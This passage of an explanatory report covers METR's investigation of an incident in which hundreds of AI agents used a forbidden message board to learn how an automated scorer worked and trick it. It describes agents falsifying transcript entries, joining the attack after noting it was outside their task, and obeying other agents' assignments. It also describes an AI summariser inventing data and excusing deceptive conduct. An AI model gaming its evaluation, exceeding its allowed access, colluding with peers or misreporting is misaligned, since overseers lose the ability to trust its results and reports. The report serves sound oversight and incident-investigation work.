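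The investigators had two main records. The first was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. Many were millions of words or word fragments long. The second was a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. With both records, the investigators could compare what an agent told the others with what it had written in its own reasoning.

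To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. It estimates that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the times of individual actions were reconstructed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so these are a better guide to motive than they might otherwise have been.

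OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any use of the board, some of which were also in the first set. The larger set corrected at least one misreading. The investigators had thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

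METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible, and they were already confident of this, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had reached its result the wrong way.

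That belief was false, since OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. An investigator with only the agents' actions and the scorer's code would probably have struggled to explain the attack, because nothing in the scorer gave the agents a reason for it. They attacked because of what they believed, which appeared in their messages and chains of thought.

To measure how common this motive was, METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list every motive each one expressed:

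| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI systems also chose a main motive for each agent. For about 60% it was interest in the scorer, and for about 30% it was interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. These motives overlap, because an agent could study another agent's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it. The 100 agents were not a random sample of the roughly 700 that took part, and METR says it had no time to check the classifications in detail. The claim that nearly all of these agents were interested in the scorer is therefore much more reliable than the split between main motives.

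Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or limited what they did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This doesn't establish that the influence of its peers was the cause, because nobody resampled that sentence, and the statements about survival in the blackmail experiments looked just as revealing.

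METR was less sure of its findings than it would have been for a smaller incident, mainly because it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This model was far stronger than the ones Zhang and colleagues had tested, but it still made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and a second reading suggested that the concern was overstated because the other agents had approved. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

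METR also depended on the company it was investigating. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the records and could remove confidential details, and it let METR quote only thirty excerpts from the chains of thought. The two agreed on seven questions, six similar to ones METR had published earlier and one added at OpenAI's request. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, with a few exceptions that it describes.

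The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They therefore couldn't do what Rajamanoharan and Nanda had done. METR's explanation suggests that many agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had known that the scorer would not read their transcripts, but nobody outside OpenAI could test this.

The agents' training may instead explain why so many joined. One researcher told METR that it had included working with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to trace such behaviour to the training that reinforced it, and expects that this could take weeks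 or months.
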